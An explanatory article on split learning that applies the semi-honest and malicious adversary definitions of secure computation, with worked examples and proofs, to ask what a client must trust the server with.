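# Semi-honest and malicious servers in split learning: what the adversary models of secure computation mean, and which one clients should assume

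## What happens in split learning, and what is the server trusted with?

Split learning trains a neural network when one party has the data and another has the computing power. The party with the data, the client, runs the first few layers on its own machine and sends their output to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The raw data never leave the client. The client might be a hospital, and the server might belong to a cloud company or a research group.

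The privacy of the data depends on how the server's operator uses what the server receives. Researchers usually make one of two assumptions about the server, both borrowed from cryptography. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. A malicious server may do anything, including sending the client false results.

Split learning comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, wanted to train one network on data from several institutions, in fields such as health care and finance, that could not share their records with each other. In the same year, Vepakomma and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to medical collaborations in *Split learning for health*. In one arrangement, a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory hold different information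 for the same diagnosis. Each runs its own first layers, and the server joins the two outputs and runs the layers that follow.

Split learning was also attractive because it reduced the computation clients had to do. Vepakomma and colleagues compared it with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and shares only the changes to it. With 100 clients training an image classifier, each client performed about 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning. In a second experiment, split learning used more network traffic per client than federated learning when there were 100 clients (6 GB against 3 GB), but less when there were 500 (1.2 GB against 2.4 GB).

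### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own adjustable numbers, called parameters, and passes the result on. Training uses examples with correct answers, called labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the labels as a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples.

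Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works from the last layer to the first. By the chain rule, a layer's gradient depends only on the gradient from the layer after it and on numbers available at the layer itself. A machine can therefore train its own layers without holding the others, which is why a network can be split between two machines.

Here *f* denotes the client's layers, with parameters θ, and *g* denotes the server's layers, with parameters φ. The last layer of *f* is the cut layer. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also uses *f* and *g* for these parts. In the basic form, which researchers call vanilla split learning, a training step runs as follows.

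1. The client takes a batch of private examples X with labels Y, computes Z = *f*(X), and sends Z and Y to the server. Z goes by the name of smashed data.
2. The server computes the prediction *g*(Z) and the loss L = ℓ(*g*(Z), Y).
3. The server backpropagates through *g*. This yields ∂L/∂φ, with which the server updates its own layers, and ∂L/∂Z, the gradient with respect to the smashed data.
4. The server sends ∂L/∂Z to the client.
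5. The client computes ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂Z · ∂Z/∂θ and updates *f*.

Suppose a toy network has one parameter on each side. The client computes *f*(x) = ax with a = 3, the server computes *g*(z) = bz with b = 0.5, and the loss is the squared error. The client has the example x = 2 with label 5, so it sends z = 6. The server predicts 3, so the loss is 4 and the gradient with respect to z is 2 × (3 − 5) × 0.5 = −2. The client receives −2 and multiplies it by x to get −4, the gradient for a. With a step size of 0.01, a rises to 3.04 and b rises to 0.74. The prediction is now about 4.5 and the loss about 0.25. The client never sees b. If the server had sent +2, the client would have lowered a to 2.96, and it could not have told from the exchange that this was the wrong direction.

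Apart from where the computation happens, split learning is ordinary training. Gupta and Raskar show that it gives the same result as training on a single machine if the starting parameters and the order of the data are the same. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the network reached 92.43% accuracy with the split and 92.45% without it. On a set of 1.2 million larger photographs, it reached 57.1% both ways.

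The smashed data can be larger than the input. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for ResNet-18, a common image network. The client sends 4,096 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, while the image itself has only 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The server sends back a gradient of the same size as the smashed data. With five clients and 100 passes through the training set, the traffic at the cut totals 152.6 GB.

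### Keeping the labels, and adding clients

In the vanilla form the server receives the labels, which may be as sensitive as the inputs, for instance when they record whether a patient has a disease. Both of the 2018 papers therefore describe a U-shaped form, in which the client also keeps the last layers, *h*, and the server has only the middle layers, *g*. The server sends *g*(Z) to the client, which finishes the prediction, computes the loss and returns the gradient with respect to *g*(Z). The server backpropagates through *g* and sends ∂L/∂Z as before. The labels and loss stay with the client, but each step takes four transmissions instead of two.

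In the original scheme, multiple clients take turns training with the server. After one client has trained for a while, the next takes over the latest version of *f* and continues with its own data. Gupta and Raskar let the clients pass on the parameters of *f* directly or through an encrypted file on a server. All clients share the same *g*.

In the relay, only one client works at a time while the others sit idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by combining split learning with federated learning. All clients compute their smashed data at the same time and send them to a main server, which runs *g*. A second server, the fed server, collects the clients' separate versions of *f*, averages them and returns the average. One variant trains copies of *g* in parallel and averages those too. Another keeps a single *g* and feeds it the smashed data one client at a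 time, in random order.

Two servers are safer than one, because a single server doing both jobs would hold *f* as well as *g* and so would know exactly how the client turned its data into Z. Thapa and colleagues would allow a single server only if it averaged the clients' parameters in encrypted form.

### Why language models have revived the method

Much of the current interest in split learning comes from fine-tuning, in which an organisation takes a large language model that someone else has trained and continues the training on its own documents. Milibari, Canini and Khayyat describe the typical client as an organisation that has a lot of data it is not allowed to share and needs outside computing power. Clients need this help because training takes a lot of memory, roughly 16 GB per billion parameters at 16-bit precision according to *Just Talk Once* (Geng, Chen and Luo, 2026). A model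 with seven billion parameters would therefore need over 100 GB, while the phone in the paper's tests has 8 GB and the small developer board has 4 GB.

Even a client with enough hardware may not be able to get the whole model. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner of a proprietary model may refuse to hand over all of its weights (parameters). Splitting the model then protects the owner's property as well as the client's documents. *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes split learning as part of training as a service, where customers rent the computation and bring the data.

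A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so its labels are the input shifted by one position, and a client that shares them has shared its text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, therefore regard computing the loss on the client as essential for language models, even though the U-shaped form doubles the traffic.

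### Who designs the network

Researchers disagree on who chooses the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. Who chooses it determines part of what the server knows about *f*.

Gupta and Raskar list control over the architecture among the server's requirements, and in their scheme the server sends the first client a description of the layers to run. In *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020), the clients instead choose the architecture and training settings among themselves and tell the server only what it needs to do its part, so the server does not know *f* at all. In Zhu and colleagues' setup, the client and server agree on the network and the cut before they start, so the server knows the architecture of *f* but not its parameters. They later relax this assumption so that the server knows only the sizes of the input and output.

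*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) considers a researcher who runs the server and controls the network's design, with health-care providers as clients. This seems the more likely arrangement in practice, since a party that lacks the machines to train a network will often lack the staff to design one.

With language models, the server may know much more than the architecture. The client's layers start as a copy of a pre-trained model, which the server's operator may well own. Miao and colleagues assume that the server knows these starting weights but not the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Jin and colleagues assume that it knows the current parameters of *f* at every step. Their system is designed without the separation that split federated learning relied on in 2020, and the server itself averages the clients' layers after each round to produce a complete model that it can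 deploy.

### What the client takes on trust

Above all, the client trusts the server to compute the gradient from the agreed loss. The client receives ∂L/∂Z as an array of the same shape as Z and applies it to *f*, but cannot recompute it because the calculation runs through the server's *g*. In the U-shaped form, the client computes the loss and the first part of the backward pass, but the server still computes the last part, from *g*(Z) back to Z. Pasquini and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of split learning, because whoever supplies the gradient decides what *f* learns and can train it for their own purpose, which is called training hijacking.

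Clients also rely on the server for validation results. During training, the parties measure the error on examples they have set aside, to see whether the network is improving and when to stop. In the vanilla form, the server holds the last layers, so it measures the error and reports it. Pasquini and colleagues observe that a server that controls this feedback can keep the training going for as long as it likes. In the U-shaped form, a client can compute the error itself, but only from outputs the server has supplied.

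A semi-honest server does both of these things correctly, but a malicious one may not, and the protocol has no step for the client to check either. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training among split learning's main limitations.

The server can analyse or keep the smashed data without departing from any of the five steps. Z has to arrive in a form that *g* can process, so in the ordinary protocol the server sees it unencrypted, and no step requires the server to delete it. Some newer designs depend on the server storing it. In the one-shot variant that Geng and colleagues propose, each client uploads its smashed data once and goes offline, and the server continues to train on the stored copy. Such a client can only hope that the server uses the copy for nothing else.

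The exposure can continue after training. In Gupta and Raskar's scheme, the server keeps its layers of the network, so a client has to send it smashed data for each new prediction. In split federated learning, the client must also trust the main server and the fed server not to pool what they hold.

Gupta and Raskar gave a reason not to worry about a curious server, though they left a rigorous analysis outside the scope of their paper. They argued that the server would need the parameters of *f* to decode Z. If *f* contains a fully connected layer with N outputs, those outputs can be reordered in N! ways without changing what the network can do, and a server that tested one ordering per second for a layer of 4,096 outputs would need longer than the age of the universe. This count only hinders a server that tries the possibilities one by one. The server in Erdoğan and colleagues' attack instead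 builds a substitute for *f* by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains the network.

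## What do "semi-honest" and "malicious" mean in secure computation?

In secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography, several parties compute a function of their private inputs without revealing them to each other. Typical tasks are an auction with sealed bids and an election with secret votes. The protocol must remain secure even if some of the parties attack it, so cryptographers imagine an adversary who controls one or more of them. They call the parties the adversary controls corrupted and the rest honest.

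"Semi-honest" and "malicious" describe how a corrupted party behaves. A semi-honest party, also called "honest-but-curious" or "passive", follows the protocol but analyses what it receives. A malicious or "active" party may run any program it likes, within realistic limits on computing time. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, add a covert adversary, who cheats only when the risk of detection is low enough. The semi-honest and malicious models each have their own definition of a secure protocol, and a protocol can meet either definition while failing the other.

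### The trusted party as a benchmark

Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Protocols*, use an auction to explain what people usually want from a secure protocol. Privacy means that the bidders learn the winning bid and nothing about the losing bids except that they were lower. Correctness means that the highest bidder wins and that nobody, including the auctioneer, can change this. Independence of inputs means that no bidder can make its bid depend on someone else's. Privacy does not guarantee independence, because under some encryption schemes anyone can turn an encryption of $100 into a valid encryption of $101, so a bidder could beat a rival by a dollar without learning the rival's bid. Hazay and Lindell also list two requirements about delivery. A corrupted party should not be able to keep honest parties from getting their outputs, and it should not get its own output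 if they do not get theirs.

A list like this makes a poor definition, because it may leave out something that matters in another application, and it is hard to check that it rules out every attack. The standard definition starts from an imaginary arrangement, called the ideal world, in which everyone trusts the same outsider. The parties send their inputs to this trusted party over private channels, and it computes the results and sends each party its own. All the properties on the list hold in the ideal world. A real protocol is secure if an adversary can do no more harm in it than in the ideal world. Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, asks to what extent parties who distrust each other can emulate the trusted party by themselves.

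The rule that the trusted party applies is called the functionality. Suppose two parties, Alice and Bob, have inputs x and y. The functionality *f* maps (x, y) to an output *f*₁(x, y) for Alice and an output *f*₂(x, y) for Bob. The outputs can differ, one can be empty, and they can depend on chance, as when the parties want to toss a coin. The choice of functionality determines what each party may learn.

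### Security against a semi-honest party

Alice's view of a protocol run consists of her input, the random numbers she used and the messages she received:

view₁(x, y) = (x, r; m₁, …, m_t)

If Alice is semi-honest, anything she can find out is something she can compute from her view. The protocol is therefore private against her if she could have produced an equivalent view on her own, from just her input and her output. The simulator is an algorithm that does this. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the definition for functionalities that involve no chance. There must be efficient simulators S₁ and S₂ such that, for all inputs x and y of the same length,

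S₁(x, *f*₁(x, y)) ≡ view₁(x, y)

S₂(y, *f*₂(x, y)) ≡ view₂(x, y)

In addition, the parties' outputs must be correct, except with negligible probability.

The sign ≡ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable, so no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other noticeably better than by guessing. More exactly, the protocol has a security parameter n, such as the length of its encryption keys. For every efficient algorithm D that outputs 0 or 1 and every polynomial p, the probability that D outputs 1 differs between the two sides by less than 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

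Suppose that Alice holds x and Bob holds y, both numbers from 0 to N − 1, and both want to know x + y mod N, the remainder when the sum is divided by N. They send each other their numbers, and each computes the total. This protocol is secure against semi-honest parties even though it reveals both inputs, because each party could work out the other's input even if a trusted party had given them only the total. Bob's simulator receives y and the total, and subtracts y from the total mod N. With N = 10, y = 4 and a total of 1, it gets 7, which is exactly the message that Alice sent.

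Now suppose that Bob only wants to know whether x is smaller than y, and Alice again sends x. If y is 4 and the answer is yes, x could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the simulator cannot reproduce Alice's message and the protocol is insecure. Sending x was secure when Bob was meant to learn the sum, because he could then compute x by subtracting y.

Comparing views is not enough when the functionality is randomized. In an example from Goldreich, Alice should receive a random string and Bob should receive nothing. In the protocol, Alice picks the string, outputs it and also sends it to Bob. A simulator can imitate Bob's view by picking another random string, even though Bob has learned Alice's string. The general definition therefore compares the view together with the outputs of both parties. The protocol fails this definition because the string the simulator picked does not match Alice's output.

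#### When the assumption is reasonable

Goldreich defends the semi-honest model as realistic in many settings, because changing a program deep inside a complex application may be hard, while recording the messages it receives is easy. The operating system may keep such records anyway. Hazay and Lindell consider the model useful when the parties essentially trust each other and want to prevent accidental leaks, or when someone can ensure that everyone runs the correct software, but they still call it rather weak.

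The semi-honest model is weak enough that some hard problems become trivial under it. Lindell gives the example of several people who want to toss a fair coin at a distance. If everyone is semi-honest, one person can toss a coin and announce the result.

A small deviation can also remove the protection completely. Lindell shows this with oblivious transfer, a task in which Alice holds two bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice must not find out which one he chose, and Bob must not learn the other. The protocol works as follows.

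1. Alice sends Bob a function that anyone can compute but only she can invert, because she has a secret key (a trapdoor) for it.
2. Bob sends back two values. For the bit he wants, he picks a starting value and applies the function to it, so he knows the inverse. For the other bit he samples a value directly, so he does not know its inverse.
3. Alice inverts both values and uses the inverses to mask her two bits.
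4. Bob removes the mask for which he knows the inverse.

Lindell proves that this protocol is secure against semi-honest parties. But if Bob produces both values by applying the function to starting values he chose, he can remove both masks and learn both bits. Alice cannot detect this, because the values look the same to her either way.

### Security against a malicious party

Security against malicious parties needs a different definition from the semi-honest one. The simulator for a semi-honest Alice starts from her input x and her output, but a malicious Alice may ignore x and use another input. She may also corrupt Bob's result, and this corruption would not appear in her own view. Lindell's definition for the malicious case therefore compares two complete executions, one with a trusted party and one without.

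If Alice is the corrupted party, the ideal execution runs as follows.

1. Bob sends his input y to the trusted party. Alice sends x, some other input x′ of the same length, or a message that she aborts.
2. If Alice aborts, the trusted party notifies Bob and the execution ends.
3. Otherwise the trusted party computes the functionality on the inputs it received and sends Alice her output.
4. Alice tells the trusted party to continue or to abort. If she continues, Bob receives his output. If she aborts, he receives only a notice of the abort.
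5. Bob outputs whatever the trusted party sent him. Alice may output anything that she can efficiently compute from what she knows.

In the real execution there is no trusted party. Bob follows the protocol π, and an adversary's program A sends messages in Alice's place. Both executions end with a pair of results, Bob's output and the adversary's output. The protocol securely computes *f* with abort if, for every efficient program A that attacks the real protocol, there is an efficient program S for the ideal execution such that, for all inputs,

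IDEAL(*f*, S) ≡ REAL(π, A)

The same must hold when Bob is the corrupted party. If the adversary has outside information, S has it too.

S is again a simulator, but here it plays the attacker in the ideal world. It can run A as a subroutine, feed it invented messages and watch how it responds to work out which input A is effectively using. It then sends that input to the trusted party. Heath (2025), in *Malicious Security*, explains that malicious security is much harder to achieve than semi-honest security because a semi-honest party runs one known program, the protocol itself, while a malicious party may run any efficient program, and each of these needs a simulator.

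Efficient here means running in polynomial time. Hazay and Lindell note that security against an adversary with unlimited computing power is generally achievable only when most of the parties are honest, which two parties cannot assume. The definition assumes the corrupted party is chosen before the protocol starts. Stronger definitions cover an attacker who breaks into a machine while the protocol is running.

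#### What the definition guarantees

The protocol preserves privacy because the adversary receives only its output in the ideal world. Its results in the real and ideal worlds are indistinguishable, so it cannot learn more from the real protocol than it would in the ideal world.

Correctness follows because the comparison includes the honest party's output. If Alice could get Bob to accept a wrong result, his output would differ between the two worlds. Lindell points out that correctness is hard to define without a trusted party, because it is unclear which input a cheating Alice has used. One could call Bob's result correct if some input of Alice's would produce it, but such an input might be impossible to find in practice, or easy to find only for someone who already knows y. In the ideal world, Alice has to give the trusted party a specific input, and the result must be correct for that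 input.

The definition also guarantees independence of inputs, because Alice must hand over her input before she receives anything. Heath gives an example of a protocol without this guarantee, in which Alice and Bob want to agree on a random bit. Alice sends a random bit x, Bob sends a random bit y, and both output x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The protocol is secure against semi-honest parties, but a malicious Bob can wait for x and send the same bit back, so that the result is always 0. When a trusted party tosses the coin, the result is 0 only half the time, so no simulator can reproduce Bob's attack.

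Heath's solution is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a locked box. Alice first sends a commitment to x, which hides the bit from Bob and prevents her from changing it. Bob then sends y, Alice opens the commitment, and Bob checks it. Encrypting x would not be enough. If Alice sent x ⊕ r, where r is another random bit, and revealed r after Bob sent y, Bob could not copy her bit, but Alice could make x whatever she liked by choosing which r to reveal.

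General methods can turn semi-honest protocols into ones that are secure against malicious parties, but De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) give high overhead, "especially in the malicious setting", as one reason few real applications use secure computation.

### What a malicious party may still do

Nothing a corrupted party can do in the ideal world counts as a breach. Goldreich lists three things that no two-party protocol can prevent: a party may refuse to take part, substitute a different input, or stop early.

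A party can gain by stopping a protocol early. In the coin toss with a commitment, Alice knows the result as soon as she receives y, while Bob has to wait for her to open the commitment, and she can refuse if she dislikes the result. Changing the order of the messages would only give Bob the advantage instead, because messages travel one at a time and one party has to learn the result first. The ideal execution therefore gives the corrupted party its output first and lets it decide whether the honest party gets one. According to Hazay and Lindell, general protocols can guarantee that everyone receives an output only if most of the parties are honest. Two parties who do not trust each other therefore have to accept security with abort.

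A malicious party can also learn a lot by choosing its input. In a homework sheet for *CS 598DH Secure Computation*, Heath describes several things that a malicious Alice might achieve and asks whether each shows that the protocol is insecure. It does only if she could not do the same with a trusted party.

| What the parties compute | What Alice achieves | Possible with a trusted party? |
|---|---|---|
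| x + y mod N | She learns all of y | Yes, she subtracts x from the total |
| x + y mod N | She makes Bob output 0 | No, she would have to know y before choosing x |
| x + y mod N | She keeps Bob from learning the total | Yes, she aborts after receiving it |
| x + y, with inputs from 0 to 7 | She makes Bob output 7 or more | Yes, she enters 7 |
| Whether x < y, with inputs from 0 to 7 | She learns whether y is at least 4 | Yes, she enters 3 |

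Only the second behaviour shows that a protocol is insecure. In the last row, Alice chooses her input so that the comparison tests something about y. If Bob entered the same y in three runs, she could choose a new input each time to halve the remaining possibilities, and would then know y exactly. Each run could still be perfectly secure under the definition, because even a good protocol can't stop the functionality's output from revealing too much.

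### A protocol that passes the stronger test and fails the weaker one

A protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against semi-honest ones, as *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) shows. This is surprising because a malicious party can do everything that a semi-honest party can, and more.

Heath's homework sheet contains a small example. Alice holds a bit x and Bob holds a bit y. Bob should learn x AND y, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and Alice should learn nothing. In the protocol, Alice sends x to Bob, and Bob computes x AND y.

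This protocol is not secure against a semi-honest Bob. If y is 0, the output is 0 whatever x is, so a trusted party would tell him nothing about Alice's bit. In the protocol, he receives the bit itself. Under the definition, Bob's simulator receives only y = 0 and the output 0, and must produce the message Alice sent. Let p be the probability that it produces a 1. If x is 0, the real message is always 0, so the probability of seeing a 1 differs by p between the simulated view and the real one. If x is 1, it differs by 1 − p. At least one of these differences is 1/2 or more, which is not negligible, so no simulator works for both values of x.

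The same protocol is secure against malicious parties. There are two cases.

If Bob is corrupted, the simulator ignores his input y and sends 1 to the trusted party. The trusted party returns x AND 1, which equals x. The simulator passes x to Bob's program as if it were Alice's message and outputs whatever the program outputs. Alice outputs nothing in either world, so the real and ideal results are identical.

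If Alice is corrupted, the simulator runs her program and reads the bit x′ that the program sends. The simulator then forwards x′ to the trusted party and tells the trusted party to continue. Bob outputs x′ AND y in both worlds. If Alice's program sends nothing, or something that is not a bit, the simulator aborts, and Bob reports an abort in both worlds.

The two verdicts differ because of what Bob may do in the ideal world. There, a malicious Bob may enter 1 instead of his real input and learn x from the trusted party, so the protocol gives him nothing more. A semi-honest Bob has to enter his real input, and if it is 0 he learns nothing about x. The malicious model gives the adversary more power both in the real protocol and in the ideal world used as the benchmark.

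Hazay and Lindell fix this mismatch by slightly changing the semi-honest definition so that a semi-honest adversary may also change the input it received. The simulator for a semi-honest Bob can then enter 1 as well, and the AND protocol is secure under both definitions. With this change, security against malicious parties always implies security against semi-honest ones. The protocol itself is unchanged, however, and still sends Alice's bit x to Bob in the clear.

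Whether the protocol is secure also depends on who receives the output. Suppose Alice should learn x AND y too, so Bob sends her the result after computing it. A malicious Bob can read x and always reply 0. To learn x, the simulator must enter 1, but the trusted party then sends x to Alice too. When x is 1, she outputs 1 in the ideal world and 0 in the real one. If the simulator aborts after learning x, Alice receives an abort notice instead of a 0. If it enters 0, it never learns x. The protocol is therefore insecure against malicious parties when Alice also receives the output.

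Security in either model is therefore a property of a protocol together with a functionality. Even if a split-learning server is semi-honest, the client's data may not be private from it. To determine whether the data is private, one has to state what the server is entitled to learn, and then check whether a simulator could produce the smashed data from that alone.

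## Does ordinary split learning meet the semi-honest definition?

Whether ordinary split learning meets the semi-honest definition depends on what the server is supposed to learn, which papers on split learning rarely specify. The definition compares the server's view with what a trusted party would have told the server, so one first has to decide what the trusted party does.

For split learning, the trusted party would take the client's records X and labels Y and the server's starting parameters φ. It would draw the client's starting parameters θ at random, train the network exactly as the two machines would, and give the client its trained layers. The architecture, batch size and number of steps are public. There are three natural choices for what the server should get. If it should get nothing, plain split learning fails the definition. If it should get its own trained layers, the protocol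 fails for at least some networks. If it should get the smashed data, the protocol passes, but the definition no longer protects anything.

### If the server should learn nothing

A client that only rents computing power would want a functionality that gives the server no output. *CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) defines one for a related arrangement, in which the server runs the first layers and the client runs the last ones. Its trusted party sends intermediate results to the client and nothing to the server. The server in *CURE* computes on encrypted numbers, which makes a security proof possible, whereas the server in plain split learning sees the numbers unencrypted.

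Vanilla split learning does not meet the definition, because the server receives the labels and a simulator without the data cannot reproduce them. It would fail even if all the labels were the same and publicly known. The U-shaped form keeps the labels at the client, but it fails too.

Suppose two different records u and v have the same label, and the client's batch is either (u, u) or (u, v). The client applies the same layers *f* to both records, so for (u, u) it sends two identical rows of activations. For (u, v) the rows differ unless *f* maps u and v to the same values. Let c be the probability of such a collision over the random choice of θ. The server can guess which batch the client has by checking whether the two rows are equal, without knowing θ.

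The trusted party gives the server nothing, so the simulator must produce this view from the server's starting parameters alone, and its output has the same distribution in both cases. Let s be the probability that it produces two equal rows. The real rows are always equal for (u, u) and equal with probability c for (u, v), so the simulated probability is off by 1 − s in the first case and |s − c| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1 − c, so at least one of them is at least (1 − c)/2.

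Suppose each record consists of two numbers, with u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and the client's only layer computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The client draws both weights at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10 and keeps them secret.

| Secret weights | The server sees, for (u, u) | The server sees, for (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 18, 18 | 18, 19 |
| 9 and 2 | 13, 13 | 13, 29 |
| 3 and 6 | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

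The two records collide only if w₂ is twice w₁, which happens for 5 of the 100 possible pairs of weights. So c is 0.05, and every simulator is off by at least 0.475 for one of the two batches. If the layer has a second output with its own random weights, the records collide only if they match on both outputs, and c falls to 0.0025. A wider layer therefore makes the server's test more reliable. Wide layers also make the weights harder to guess, which is why Gupta and Raskar recommended them, but the server does not have to guess the weights.

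The definition tolerates a difference between the real and simulated views that vanishes as the security parameter grows, but plain split learning has no security parameter to increase. Because training is random, the general definition applies, which compares the view together with both parties' outputs. The protocol still fails, since a difference in the view alone is enough to tell the real pair from the simulated one.

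#### Does it matter that the server can spot duplicates?

Learning which records are equal can reveal patients' data in a table with a few columns, such as age group, sex and test result, because many patients have the same record. A server operator who knows one patient's record and its place in the batch then knows the record of every patient whose row matches. For photographs, learning equality is often harmless, because exact duplicates are rare.

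Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe a closely related mistake. Two parties want to find the names that appear on both of their lists, so each publishes a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of every name. The hash function is public, so either party can hash every plausible name and look for matches. Lindell and Pinkas attribute the problem to the function being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same name, and recommend encryption that includes fresh randomness, so that equal inputs no longer look equal. A split-learning server that does not know θ can only compare rows with each other, but one that knows θ, as Jin and colleagues assume for language models, can run candidate records through *f* and look for matches in the same way.

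Encodings made with secret weights can also reveal much more than whether two inputs are equal. NeuraCrypt was a scheme for publishing medical images in encoded form so that others could train on them. It passed every image through the same neural network with secret random weights, then shuffled the pieces of the result. Its designers publicly challenged others to match a list of encodings to a list of the original images. Random guessing gets one match right on average. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine.

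They first trained a similarity measure on random networks of their own and used it to match images to encodings. The matches were poor at first, but they improved them over several rounds until they could also train a copy of the secret network. They estimated that 60 pairs of images and encodings would be enough to determine its roughly 30 million parameters. A split-learning server does not usually have the original records to match against, and the client's weights change during training. But the result shows that a network with random weights can leave enough information in an encoding to identify the original image.

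#### Noise and dropout

The duplicate test requires *f* to give equal records the same output. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations by the average and spread of the batch, preserves this equality. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, does not, and neither does added noise. With dropout or noise, the server can still check whether two rows are unusually close, but the short proof no longer applies.

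*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit that also covers randomised encodings, provided the attacker can run the encoding itself. If the encodings let a learner predict many unrelated yes-or-no properties of the records, the attacker can train a predictor for each property, apply them all to an unknown encoding, and compare the predictions with the true properties of two candidate records. One predictor may separate the candidates only slightly, but many together can do it reliably. Noise therefore fully protects a record from a split-learning server that knows *f* only if it also destroys much of the smashed data's usefulness.

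### If the server should learn its trained layers

In Gupta and Raskar's scheme the server keeps its layers after training, so the trusted party could give it the trained φ. The argument about duplicates then does not carry over directly, because training on (u, u) usually produces a different φ than training on (u, v), which gives the simulator some information about which batch the client used. Repeating the proof requires two datasets that lead to the same φ but different smashed data.

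Such datasets exist for the toy network from the first section, in which the client computes z = ax, the server computes bz, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the client has three records, all with label 5, and uses all three in every step. If the loss adds up the three squared errors, the gradients are

∂L/∂b = 2a(ab·Σx² − 5·Σx)

∂L/∂a = 2b(ab·Σx² − 5·Σx)

The records affect training only through their sum and the sum of their squares. The records 0, 21, 21 and the records 1, 16, 25 both add up to 42, and their squares both add up to 882, so each party ends with the same parameters whichever dataset the client has. A trusted party that gave the server its trained b would therefore tell it nothing about which of the two datasets the client has.

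In the actual protocol, a client with a = 3 sends 0, 63, 63 for the first dataset and 3, 48, 75 for the second. For any nonzero a, the server sees a repeated number for the first dataset and three different numbers for the second, even if the client shuffles the records. No simulator can produce the right view for both datasets, so the protocol is insecure for this functionality as well.

This proves that the toy network fails the definition, but the question remains open for larger networks. It is much harder to construct two datasets that give a deep network exactly the same server layers. A large φ may also contain a lot of information about the training data, and the more it contains, the easier simulation becomes.

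The answer also depends on how often the trusted party gives the server its updated layers. In the worked example of a training step, b rose from 0.5 to 0.74 with a step size of 0.01, so the gradient for b was −24. Anyone who knows this gradient, the label 5 and the old value of b can solve 2(0.5z − 5)z = −24, which gives z = 4 or z = 6. The client had sent 6. If the server received its layers after every step, a simulator could therefore narrow the smashed data to two values in this small case. With larger batches, the gradient adds up contributions from many records and reveals less about each.

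There is a more general reason to expect failure when the server should get only the final layers. Carlini and colleagues' 2020 paper considers protocols in which each party encodes its data and sends them once. Whoever receives the encodings can encode a fresh dataset, add it and train another model, as often as they like, while a trusted party would have returned only one model. Geng and colleagues propose a one-shot form of split learning that works this way. In ordinary split learning, a server can also keep the smashed data from the last pass and train new layers on them. This makes it unlikely that the server could have learned the same things from φ, but does not prove that it could not.

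### If the server should learn the smashed data

One can also let the trusted party send the server the smashed data at every step, along with the labels (in the vanilla form) or the gradients that the client returns (in the U-shaped form). The simulator then copies the server's starting parameters and everything the trusted party sent. The result is exactly the server's view, because the server receives nothing else in the protocol. With this trusted party, ordinary split learning is secure against a semi-honest server, and the proof does not use any property of *f*.

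The proof would also work if *f* left its input unchanged. The client would send its raw records, the trusted party would send the same records, and the simulator would copy them. Any protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if its functionality gives each party everything that party sees during the protocol.

Carlini and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of privacy. Physical privacy means that the parties learn nothing beyond the protocol's output, while functional privacy concerns what the output itself reveals. They point out that a protocol that outputs everyone's training data trivially satisfies physical privacy. The sum protocol from the previous section has physical privacy but no functional privacy, because the total reveals each input. Lindell and Pinkas write that secure computation does not address whether the parties should compute the function.

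It can still be reasonable to declare some leakage. Researchers on searchable encryption, which lets a server search files it cannot read, sometimes specify what the server may learn as a leakage function. Such a declaration is useful once someone has examined how much the leakage reveals. For split learning, this means finding out how much of X the server can recover from Z. Researchers have mostly done this by trying to reconstruct the data.

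### An assumption about the server, or part of a theorem

In secure computation, "semi-honest" appears in theorems stating that a protocol securely computes a functionality against semi-honest adversaries. Split learning papers mostly use the word in the threat model section, to describe how the server behaves. Such a theorem requires a functionality and a simulator in addition to that description.

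In 2020, Thapa and colleagues informally described a server or client that becomes "curious though still honest". They called it "highly unlikely" that the main server could infer the raw data if the client's fully connected layers are large enough, but they gave no simulator. They also used differential privacy, adding noise to the client's updates and activations to limit how much any one record can change the probability of an output. This is a formal guarantee, but it differs from semi-honest security, and its strength depends on the amount of noise.

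*Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023) adopts a "semi-honest threat model". The client and the server both follow the protocol correctly, but each may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The server tries to reconstruct the raw data from the activations and gradients it receives. The client encrypts its activations, and the design relies on the security of that encryption, but the paper defines no functionality and proves no theorem about the protocol as a whole.

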